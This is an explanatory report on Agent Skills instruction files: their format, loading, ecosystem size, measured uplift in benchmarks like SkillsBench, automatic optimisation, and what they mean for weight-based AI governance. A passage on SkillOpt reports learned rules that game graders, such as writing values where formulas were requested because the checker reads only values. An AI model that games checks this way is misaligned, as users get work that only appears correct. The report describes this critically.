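# AI capabilities distributed as plain-text instruction files, and how they can be governed

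## What is a skill file, and how did it become a way to distribute capability?

A skill file is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can open when it meets a particular kind of task. The folder always contains a text file named SKILL.md, and it may also hold scripts and reference material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 under the name "Agent Skills", and its competitors soon adopted it. Skill files can greatly improve an agent's results without changing the underlying model. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average rise from 33.9% to 50.5% of tasks solved.

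Skill files are awkward for AI governance because most rules meant to control what AI systems can do apply to the model, either to its weights or to the amount of computation used to train it. A skill file is usually a few pages of text that anyone can write or copy.

### The layers of an agent

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in the text it receives. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. During training, computers run huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, training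 a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

After training a model, some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example is a 200-gigabyte download.

A model alone only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. A harness is a program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to files and other software. It sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model's reply may include a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model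 for the next step. All the text available to the model at a given moment is its context, which has a limited length.

A skill file enters this loop as more text. Li and colleagues write that a skill is neither weights nor an executable tool, and that it becomes usable only through a harness that can find and open it. Engineers use the term "scaffold" for everything around the weights, including the harness, prompt, tools and skill files.

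### What the folder contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, sets few requirements. SKILL.md must begin with a short header containing a name and a description. The name can have at most 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the header and can take any form. Three subfolders are customary but optional: "scripts" for programs the agent can run, "references" for longer documentation, and "assets" for resources such as templates and lookup tables.

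Here is an invented example. An office that monitors rivers receives water-level readings from automatic gauges and wants an agent to clean them.

```
river-gauge-cleaning/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/flag_spikes.py
├── references/datum-changes.md
└── assets/report-template.md
```

The SKILL.md might read:

```
---
name: river-gauge-cleaning
description: Cleans water-level records from river gauges. Use when
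  a task involves gauge-height data with gaps, spikes or odd jumps.
---

1. Convert all times to UTC. Our loggers stay on winter time all year.
2. Treat -999 as a missing reading, never as a water level.
3. Run scripts/flag_spikes.py. It marks readings that differ by more
   than 0.5 m from both neighbours.
4. Keep the marked readings, but label them "suspect".
5. Interpolate across missing readings for up to one hour. Leave
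   longer gaps empty.
6. If the level jumps and stays there, read references/datum-changes.md
   first. Someone may have moved the gauge.
7. Before finishing, check that the output has as many rows as the input.
```

A capable model can already explain interpolation and write its own spike filter, but it has to be told that this office's loggers ignore summer time or that someone moved a gauge. Jones makes the same point more generally in *Agent Skills*, written for the industry foundation that now hosts the standard. An agent may be able to do a task but lack knowledge of a team's process or of what a good result looks like.

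Real skill files are about this small. Across the roughly 767,000 folders that Li and colleagues could copy and inspect, the median SKILL.md was 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 1,200 tokens. The 200 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example are about forty million times larger. SKILL.md was the only file in 59.9% of the folders, but some folders were much larger, including one of more than 1.6 gigabytes.

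### How an agent loads it

An agent's context is too limited to hold a hundred skill files at once. The format therefore has the agent load them in stages, a design Anthropic calls progressive disclosure.

1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. Agent Skills puts the cost at about 100 tokens each, so a hundred skills take up some 10,000 tokens. Their full texts, at the median length, would take 120,000.
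2. A user asks the agent to tidy up some strange readings from a river station. The model compares the request with the descriptions, finds that one fits, and has the harness read that SKILL.md into the context in full. The specification recommends keeping this text under 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent follows the instructions and opens other files only when it needs them. It runs the spike script, and only the script's output enters the context. If the water level never jumps, the agent never reads the note on moved gauges.

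Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a real skill for working with PDFs. Claude understood PDFs well but had little ability to manipulate them, for instance to fill in a form. The skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which Claude opens only when it needs to fill in a form, and includes a Python script that extracts the form fields. Claude can run the script without reading either the code or the PDF into its context. Because Claude can leave most of a skill's folder unread, Anthropic describes the amount of material a skill can carry as "effectively unbounded".

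The weak point is the matching in the second step, because it relies on the model's judgement and no compiler checks it. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vague description can keep the agent from opening the file. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Unclear instructions can also lead to wrong work without any error message.

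### Prompts, retrieval, tools and fine-tuning

The office could also paste its seven rules into every request. The model would then receive the same words, so in one sense a skill file is just a stored prompt. The format adds a condition for use and a fixed place for scripts. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent skills, makes the distinction formal by defining a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the test for being finished, and R is the interface through which an agent calls it. In the river example, the description serves as C, the steps and the script as π, the row count as T, and the name as part of R. A plain prompt template has only the text. The SKILL.md format is looser than the survey's definition. It does not require a finishing test, so plenty of files could satisfy the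 specification without being skills in the survey's sense.

Some developers already kept instructions for agents in text files, and when skills launched, they objected that the idea was too simple to count as a feature. The programmer Willison (2025) reported this objection in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, but saw the simplicity as the main attraction.

Document retrieval searches a collection for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context. For the river office, it might find the history of a station. Li and colleagues classify retrieval as a source of facts and skill files as a source of procedure. The distinction is not strict, because a retrieved passage can come from a manual, but a skill file is loaded whole, with its steps in order.

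A tool performs a single operation. The spike script is nearly a tool, and the skill file around it covers when to run the script and what to do with the results. Tools also take up context. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an earlier Anthropic standard, and Willison noted that GitHub's official MCP connection used tens of thousands of tokens before any work began. A skill uses a few dozen tokens until the agent needs it.

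Fine-tuning, unlike the other methods, changes the model's weights. The office would collect examples of well-cleaned data and continue the model's training on them. Li and colleagues say that doing this for each field is expensive and sacrifices generality. The result also applies to only one model, so a new model would have to be trained again. Because fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, a rule about weights or training compute can apply to it, whereas writing SKILL.md produces no weights for such a rule to cover.

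### From product feature to shared standard

Jiang and colleagues trace the idea behind skill files to cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which decades ago treated knowing how to do something as a separate kind of memory. Voyager, a language-model agent that played Minecraft, already stored its successful solutions as reusable code. Such libraries were built within particular research systems, and Anthropic contributed a format that people could share.

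Skill files began as a feature of Anthropic's products. *Introducing Claude Skills*, the company's announcement of 16 October 2025, said that a skill would work across the Claude apps, Claude Code and the company's API. On the same day, Willison noted that skills could work with any agent that had access to files and could run commands. A user could point Codex or Gemini CLI at a skill folder and ask the agent to read it, even though neither product had built-in support for skills.

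Within weeks, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and had written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" but heavily under-specified, and noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of adopters. A day later, OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation. The adopters that Agent Skills lists now include Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Mistral's coding agent and a Google app that runs open models on a phone.

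Distribution also became easier when the web company Vercel released an installer that adds a skill with a single command. *Introducing skills the open agent skills ecosystem* names 17 agents that people had already used it with. The same announcement launched skills.sh, a public directory. Large firms started to publish official skills for their own services, and in July 2026 *@skills* (2026) counted 138 from Amazon's cloud division and 92 from Google. This appeals to firms because one command-line program and one skill file reach every agent that can run commands, so they don't have to maintain a separate connection for each. Companies also use skills internally. Jones reports that engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills and use them with whichever agent they prefer, including Claude and Codex.

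On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced the gift together with projects from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. The foundation received the standard's name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation, but not the skill files that people have written in the format. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the specification as individuals, and anyone may use it without joining the foundation. At the time, Anthropic reported totals of more than 70 agent platforms, 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations.

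### How many skill files there are

Jones makes clear that the figure of 1 million covers only listings on skills.sh, and cites Vercel, which runs that directory, for the number of installations. An installation puts a folder on a machine, but an agent may never open it. Other counts are higher because they cover different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| about 1,000,000 | listings on skills.sh, October 2026 (Jones) |
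| 2,014,000 | GitHub, marketplaces and partner companies, added together (Li and colleagues) |
| 3,797,117 | SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories, copies included, July 2026 (Destefanis and colleagues) |
| 1,877,981 | different texts among those GitHub files (Destefanis and colleagues) |

The SkillsBench figure of about 2 million combines 234,896 skills found directly on GitHub and similar sources, 1,773,213 from marketplaces and 5,891 from partners. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each group but not between groups. If the river office put its folder on GitHub and a marketplace listed it, the total would include the folder twice. Such double counting is probably common, because *Context Matters* (2026), a security study of several marketplaces, found that GitHub hosts most of the skills and that the marketplaces mainly help people discover them.

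Light editing inflates the totals further, because a copy with one changed line counts as a new text when a comparison looks only for identical files. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares the header, prose and code of two skills separately and then estimates whether one is a version of the other. It found 139 of 150 known pairs in a test set. When applied to 137,470 skills, it removed about 81,000 and left 56,043 distinct ones, whereas a search for exact copies removed only about 20,000. The result depends on how one distinguishes a copy from a new work, but it suggests that the number of different skills is well below any of the headline figures. Of the matching pairs, 95.3% linked skills by different authors, and the files usually carried no record of where they had come from.

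## How can text make a model more capable when its weights do not change?

The same weights can produce a better response when the model is given different text. At each step, the model computes p(next token | c, θ), the probability of each possible next token given the context c and the weights θ. Training changes θ, while a skill file changes c, which affects which commands the agent runs, what it reads next and when it stops.

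An instruction file can improve an agent's work in four ways. It may supply a fact or procedure missing from the model's training. It may direct the model to a method that the model knows but would not have chosen. It may come with a script that does a step the same way every time. And it may prescribe a check that can help the agent catch its own errors.

### One river record, with and without the file

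Suppose the river office asks an agent to clean one gauge's July record. The logger runs on Central European winter time, one hour ahead of UTC. Without the skill file, the agent treats a reading stamped 14:00 as summer time and converts it to 12:00 UTC, when the correct time is 13:00. It cannot infer the logger's setting from the water levels, however well it reasons. The skill file gives the setting, so the agent subtracts one hour instead of two.

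The gauge also produced no readings for six hours during a storm. The level was 2.1 metres before the gap and 2.3 metres after it. A common way to fill a gap is to draw a straight line across it, which here would hide any flood peak that occurred in between. The model was already able to leave a long gap empty, and the file's one-hour limit makes it do so. In this step, the file adds no hydrology and only determines which method the model uses.

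The next readings are 1.20, 1.22, 4.90 and 1.23 metres. Without the office's script, the agent writes its own spike filter, perhaps with a fixed limit in July and a statistical one in August, and the two months are no longer comparable. The script marks 4.90 every time, because that reading differs from both neighbours by more than 0.5 metres. For the same reason, when a fast flood rises from 1.2 to 1.9 to 2.7 metres, the script wrongly marks the genuine reading of 1.9. The office would lose that reading if another rule did not keep marked readings in the record.

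Finally, the agent's code drops 14 rows that had no reading, a common accident in data cleaning. Without the file, the agent reports that it has finished, but with it, the agent counts the rows, finds 2,962 instead of 2,976 and goes back to repair the table. This check would not catch the wrong time zone, since shifting the times does not change the number of rows.

### How much each mechanism contributes

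Text can supply information that a model lacks. Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* explains that a model is trained without information about itself and may also lack information about later changes to software libraries. Google wrote a skill with current information about its Gemini models and its libraries, along with sample code. With the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate on 117 coding tasks rose from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

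A gain like this can shrink when a newer model learns the same facts in training. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 70% without the skill but still needed it to reach 90%. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes skills of this kind, which may become unnecessary as models improve, from skills that record a team's own way of working. The second kind lasts longer, and the river office's file is mostly of that kind.

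Text may only rarely help by supplying missing facts, however. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 528 sets of runs in which agents attempted a task with no help, with cleaned-up logs of earlier attempts, or with a SKILL.md distilled from the same logs. The agents succeeded in 59.1% of cases with no help, 55.9% with the logs and 61.9% with the skill. The modest gain over no help is an average that includes skills distilled entirely from failures. A language model classified how each skill had affected the run, and judged that the skill had given the agent a usable procedure in 65.7% of cases and knowledge it lacked in only 4.5%. The design favours that result, since a skill distilled from agents' own attempts will contain few facts that agents could not have found out. The figures also do not separate the choice of method from the checks, because the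 label "procedure" covers both.

Skills reduced some kinds of failure much more than others. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without a skill to 0.2% of runs with one. Wrongly formatted output fell from 7.4% to 3.2%, but faulty algorithms only from 8.3% to 7.4%. The agent also had a new problem in runs with a skill, misapplying or ignoring the guidance in 10.0% of them.

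Scripts matter partly because an agent may skip a written step, whereas a program runs every line. *SIGIL* (2026) measured how closely GPT-4o, a 2024 model, followed the procedures in 11 skills and found average adherence of 32.6%. Rewriting the instructions with an automatic optimiser raised this only to 37.2%, while compiling each procedure into explicitly coordinated steps raised it to 100%. Newer models probably follow prose more closely than GPT-4o did. Adherence also does not guarantee success, since the procedure itself may be bad.

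Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, tested the effect of checks fairly directly. They ran two models with and without a general skill that requires a fresh, complete check before the agent declares a task finished. Success rates were higher with the skill in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GPT-6-Luna on command-line tasks, where the rate fell by two points. The largest gains came on business workflows, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 36.4% to 45.0% and GPT-6-Luna from 27.5% to 37.2%.

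A check can also hurt performance on tasks that don't need it. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) examined a rule that made an agent confirm which contact a name referred to before requesting a payment. The rule's estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, where names were ambiguous, and −0.67 on tasks involving a single app, where the agent wasted effort on irrelevant contacts. The average was −0.03, so someone who looked only at the average would think the rule had almost no effect.

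The mechanisms often depend on one another. In *ScienceCUA* (2026), agents that operate scientific software were given procedures, reference facts or both. In one task, an agent with only the facts used up its budget looking for where to load a script. An agent with only the procedure loaded the script but left the calculation in symbolic form. An agent with both got a result, corrected it after seeing the output and finished the task.

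### Inference, systems and asset gains

Skill files are one of several ways to improve an AI system without a better base model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements non-model gains and divides them into three main types.

Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from using more computation while it works, for instance by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on some benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

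Systems gain comes from what people build around or add to a model after its standard training, such as tools, prompts and arrangements of several agents. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Systems gain also includes improvements from fine-tuning for a narrow use, which does change the weights.

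Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers did not have, such as classified data, undisclosed vulnerabilities or specialised hardware. Outsiders cannot see these assets, so they have trouble estimating what a model could do with them.

A skill file is a systems gain by its form, but its content can produce either of the other two. A rule such as "check the result again" makes the agent take more turns, and extra turns are expensive because the harness usually resends the whole conversation each time. If the fixed part of the prompt has F tokens and the conversation grows by h tokens per turn, then over R turns the model reads

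X = R·F + h·R(R − 1)/2 tokens.

With F = 5,000 and h = 1,000, the model reads 290,000 tokens in a task of 20 turns and 341,000 in a task of 22, so 10% more turns means almost 18% more reading. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that the same increase in turns raised reading by about 14 to 16%. Some of the apparent benefit of good instructions may therefore come from extra computation.

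Skills can also reduce token use. Google reported that a model given its skill and a live connection to its documentation used 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than with an ordinary prompt. Some of that reduction may come from failing less often, because failed attempts also use tokens.

Whether a gain counts as an asset gain depends on who holds the information. If a laboratory writes an unpublished method into a SKILL.md, its agent makes an asset gain. Goemans and colleagues expect asset gains to be a problem for model-level governance only with the few actors who hold restricted assets. That is reasonable for a military test range, which cannot be copied and sent to others, but less reassuring for knowledge that fits in a text file, because anyone could install it after a single leak.

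### Improving a file automatically

People no longer have to write and revise skill files by hand. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains the file in a loop while the model stays fixed. The method needs tasks that a program can score, divided into one group to learn from, one to select edits and one for the final test.

1. The agent attempts a batch of learning tasks, 40 by default, with the current skill file. The harness records every action and score.
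2. A second model, the optimiser, reads the failures and successes separately in groups of eight. It looks for patterns that recur and proposes additions, deletions and replacements.
3. The optimiser merges overlapping proposals, ranks them and keeps only a few. The default limit starts at four edits and falls to two.
4. The agent attempts the selection tasks with the edited file. SkillOpt keeps the edits only if the score is strictly higher than before. Otherwise it restores the old file and shows the failed edits to the optimiser in later steps, so that it does not propose them again.
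5. After each full pass through the learning tasks, the optimiser compares results on the same 20 tasks under the old and new versions. It writes longer-term guidance into a section that ordinary edits cannot touch.

Yang and colleagues model this on how developers train weights. Gradient descent repeatedly applies the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) to the weights θ, where L measures the model's error, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

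| Training weights | SkillOpt |
|---|---|
| weights | text of the skill file |
| batch of examples | batch of attempted tasks |
| gradient | edits proposed after reading the logs |
| learning rate | maximum number of edits per step |
| momentum from earlier steps | guidance carried over between passes |
| validation tasks that monitor progress | selection tasks that can veto any edit |

The analogy is weakest for the gradient. Calculus gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each weight, while the optimiser's edits are informed guesses about which sentence would have helped. The veto makes up for bad guesses, so the procedure is closer to guided trial and error. It also takes far less compute than training. The GPT-5.5 runs used between 20.8 and 213.8 million tokens per benchmark. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so for the 100-billion-weight model in the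 earlier example this would be at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of the compute used in its original training.

On six benchmarks, SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average score on the final test from 58.8% to 82.3%. Scores rose from 41.8% to 80.7% on spreadsheet tasks and from 33.1% to 72.1% on questions about office documents. Much of the average gain was possible without the loop. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.5% with files it wrote in one attempt and 73.7% with files written by human experts, the latter about nine points below its score with SkillOpt. Across the seven models that Yang and colleagues tested, the average gain over no skill was 17.6 points.

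The finished files were only 379 to 1,995 tokens long and contained one to four accepted rounds of edits. They also worked outside the setting that produced them. A spreadsheet skill SkillOpt developed in the Codex harness raised GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%.

Some of the learned rules are plainly good practice, such as reopening a saved workbook to check for cells left blank. Others are more useful for passing the test than for doing real work. One has the agent write computed values into a spreadsheet even when the request mentions formulas, because the grading program reads only values. A user who wanted a working formula would be worse off. Another, for multiple-choice mathematics, has the agent choose the strongest statement it can justify over weaker ones that are also true, which raises the score without making the model better at proving theorems.

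Zhou and colleagues later applied SkillOpt and two similar methods to longer tasks, starting each time from the hand-written checking skill described above. The 16 resulting files were on average only 0.1 points better than the original on new tasks, and agents using them read about 16% more tokens. Scores had improved during development, but there were at most 30 selection tasks and each run involved a lot of luck, so the best of several candidates would look good even if none had improved. When they replayed the selection with identical copies of the starting file, the gains reported for SkillOpt and GEPA with DeepSeek appeared by chance in 56 to 94% of replays.

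Yang and colleagues measured the original SkillOpt results on separate test tasks, so chance does not explain them. The quality of the starting skill probably explains more. When Zhou and colleagues started with a three-word skill, SkillOpt and GEPA raised GPT-6-Luna's success on business workflows by 18 and 19 points, but only to the same level as in runs that started from the hand-written skill. Neither method improved success on customer-service tasks. Automatic editing seems much better at finding a sound procedure where there was none than at improving one that already works.

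Better loops may change that. Zhou and colleagues calculate that requiring an edit to win twice would cut the share of worthless edits accepted from 24–41% to 6–17%, but would also reject some good ones. *WikiSkill* (2026) keeps a store of lessons that the editing model can consult in every round, which raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score from 48.7% to 63.7%. When the working agent could also read the store during development, the final result fell to 60.9%, possibly because the agent took its answers from the store and exposed fewer gaps in the skill.

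### A new capability or a hidden one?

Researchers disagree about which capabilities count as latent in a model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training. By that definition, everything a skill file achieves was already latent. It is hard to accept that this was true of the river office's logger setting, because no model contained it in any form.

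Much of the benefit of a skill file could come from making a model succeed more often at tasks it already solves occasionally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a wide band of such tasks between those a model has practically no chance of solving and those it solves reliably. Zhou and colleagues looked at which tasks an agent solved at least once in three attempts. With automatically edited skill files, the agent gained 57 tasks and lost 62, so the files did not widen its range. The hand-written skill they started from did better, gaining 36 tasks and losing 13 compared with no skill. Three attempts are too few to show that any of those 36 tasks was impossible without the skill.

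*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information about a task a model's weights already hold. It defines C(T_δ | θ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T with access to the weights θ. The information in the weights is the difference between C(T_δ), the length needed without them, and C(T_δ | θ). Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. For models with 3 to 32 billion weights, additions as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. By this measure, when a five-kilobyte SKILL.md turns failure into success, nearly all the information came from the weights.

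A short text can still contain information that is hard to obtain, such as the combination of a safe. The SkillOpt experiments come closer than length does to measuring this difficulty. In some of them, the model being improved also acted as its own optimiser, and it achieved 56 to 74% of the gain that a stronger optimiser did. Its only outside help was a short starting text, the tasks and their scores, so most of the improvement was already within its reach.

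For someone setting rules, this difference in difficulty matters more than the choice of word. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while teaching a new one faces a higher and more predictable barrier. The two cases can look identical beforehand, because the model fails in both. If a dangerous ability is latent, banning one skill file will achieve little, since anyone with the model and a way to score its attempts could produce another. The developer has to look for the ability in the model itself. If the file supplies scarce knowledge, testing the model alone cannot reveal the danger, and it makes more sense to protect the knowledge.

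The base model still limits what either kind of file can do, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge as a reason not to put much weight on non-model gains. They answer that such gains let more people reach a given level of capability, even if the best systems remain out of their reach. The spreadsheet results illustrate both points. The small GPT-5.4-nano scored 42.5% with its optimised file, slightly more than the much stronger GPT-5.5 scored without one. With its own file, GPT-5.5 scored 80.7%.

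A regulator could use the self-improvement experiment as a rough test by having the model try to write the missing file itself and measuring how much of the gain it recovers. This works only where a program can score the attempts, so it would be much harder for laboratory work, where each score might require a real experiment.

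## How is the uplift from a skill file measured, and how large is it?

The uplift from a skill file is the difference between an agent's results with the file and its results without it. SkillsBench puts the average at 16.6 percentage points, but that figure is for agents that already have a good file for the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to search a collection of 34,198 files that contained none written for its tasks, it gained only 3 points. Two other models did slightly worse than they did with no files.

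### Comparing the same agent with and without the file

An agent's score depends on its model, its harness, the task and the computer it works on. Paired evaluation keeps these the same and changes only whether the agent has the skill file. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues start every run in a new container, an isolated environment with the same data and software each time. In half of the runs, the container also holds a folder of skills, which the agent may open or ignore. When the agent finishes, a program marks its output as a pass or a fail.

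One run with a skill file and one without it are weak evidence of the file's effect, because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a file has no effect and the agent passes half the time with or without it. In a quarter of pairs, the agent will fail with the file and pass without it, which looks as if the file did harm. In another quarter, it will pass with the file and fail without it. For this reason, Zhang (2026) warns in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* against counting every task that fails with the file and passes without it as one the file made worse. Li and colleagues run each task three times in each condition, average the results for each task, and then average across tasks.

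The simplest summary is the difference between the two pass rates in percentage points. Researchers also report the normalised gain, which is the share of the remaining failures that the file removes:

g = (pass with − pass without) / (1 − pass without)

With GPT-5.5 in Codex, skills raised the pass rate from 46.8% to 66.5%, a gain of 19.7 points. Without skills the agent failed 53.2% of the time, so g = 0.197 / 0.532 = 0.37, which means the skills removed 37% of the failures.

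The two measures can rank agents differently. GLM 5.1 gained the most points, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI had a slightly higher normalised gain (38.7% against 38.1%) because it started higher, at 36.0%. Near the top of the scale, normalised gain can make a trivial change look large. An agent that goes from 98% to 99% has a normalised gain of 50%, though it solves only one more task in a hundred.

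### What SkillsBench found

SkillsBench has 87 tasks, which Li and colleagues selected from 400 submissions. They estimate that a human specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of them and more than four hours for 28. They ran the tasks on 18 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 9,396 runs.

A skill that contained the answer to its task would make the comparison worthless, so the benchmark has several safeguards. Contributors must draw on public skills or their own earlier experience, and each skill must cover a class of problems. The task description never names the skills. An automatic check rejects skills that contain the task's filenames, specific numbers, expected output or commands copied from the reference solution. A human reviewer then examines each submission.

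All 18 combinations did better with skills. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, with a mean normalised gain of 25.5%. Gains ranged from 4.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. They also depended on the harness, with Claude Opus 4.7 gaining 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, and varied widely by field of work.

| Field | Gain (pp) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
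|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

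Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, because models have seen a great deal of code and mathematics but fewer of the specialised procedures that scientists and security analysts use. That is plausible, but some of the groups are very small. On a task about detecting network intrusions, agents went from 0% to 81.5%, and that rise alone adds almost 12 points to the average for its group of seven tasks.

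In another such task, agents had to use streamflow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard US method for estimating how often floods occur, and gave the function calls for it. The pass rate rose to 68.5%. A few tasks like this account for much of the overall result. The ten with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average and contribute 7.7 points of the benchmark's 16.6-point average gain.

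Tasks gained 19.0 points when the skill's instructions were short, 21.5 when they were medium-length, 14.5 when they were longer, and 0.7 when they were longest, though the last group had only five tasks. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but those with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive documentation. However, these figures compare different tasks, and a task that needs a long manual may be harder to help with.

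*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested length more directly by shortening the skills for 40 of the tasks. When a program cut the text by 22% by deleting sentences, GPT-5.4 Mini's success rate barely changed, going from 42.5% to 44.2%. When a language model rewrote the skills to be shorter, success fell to between 29.2% and 37.5%, though the study was too small to rule out chance. Shortening an existing file therefore doesn't seem to bring the benefit that the comparison between tasks suggests.

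Agents may have trouble with many skills partly because they have to coordinate them. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept each task's skills the same and varied the plan for using them. Plans that gave the goal of each stage, or showed which step needed which earlier output, worked better than plans that only listed the order in which to use the skills. On tasks with five or six skills, plans that showed these dependencies scored 3 to 12 points higher than plans that gave only the goals.

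Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below their results with no skills, while the benchmark's curated skills raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Based on the logs, the drop seems to have causes other than an inability to write useful skills. In ten of twelve audited runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill it had been given. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took up the time meant for the task.

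Some of the self-written skills also stated errors as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, which put the calculated mass off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so it isn't clear that this was an error. In the SkillOpt experiments, by contrast, files that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt raised its average by almost 8 points. A regulator who asks a model to write its own file and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the ability.

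All these figures come from the latest version of SkillsBench. Many studies still cite the first version, from February 2026, which has different figures. For example, *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that skills worsened performance on 16 of 84 tasks.

### Files that make the result worse

In the latest version, skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Each task has 54 runs per condition (18 combinations, three runs each), so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to only four extra failures, and a drop of 1.9 points amounts to one. Many of these drops could be due to chance.

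An average over 18 combinations can also hide real harm to some of them. Cheng and colleagues ran the same 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. On 32 tasks (36.8%), the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of those reversals are probably chance too, but the logs show a plausible cause: one agent struggles to carry out a procedure that another handles well. When Li and colleagues compared runs on the tasks that got worse, they found similar problems, such as a skill that prescribed an elaborate optimisation where a simple calculation would have worked, or a solver that the agent could not debug.

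Dong and colleagues deliberately looked for such failures and collected 125 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with one skill but passed it with no skill or with a similar one. The skill was meant for a different kind of task in only two cases. In 86, a relevant skill led the agent to get part of the work wrong or leave it out. One task required net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent gave the bare ratio, which was 100 times too small. Another required the language model's settings to be adjustable, but the agent copied the skill's example, which showed only the settings for document search, and left out the others. A registry that checked only whether a skill suited the topic would miss nearly all of these failures.

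They also found 182 cases in which the agent passed but needed more than twice as many tokens or twice as much time. The most common cause, in 67 cases, was excessive testing and checking.

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Dong and colleagues were searching for failures among thousands of possible comparisons. In 87 of the 125 failed tasks, the successful run used a different skill, so the agent might also have failed without any skill.

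### When the agent has to find the file

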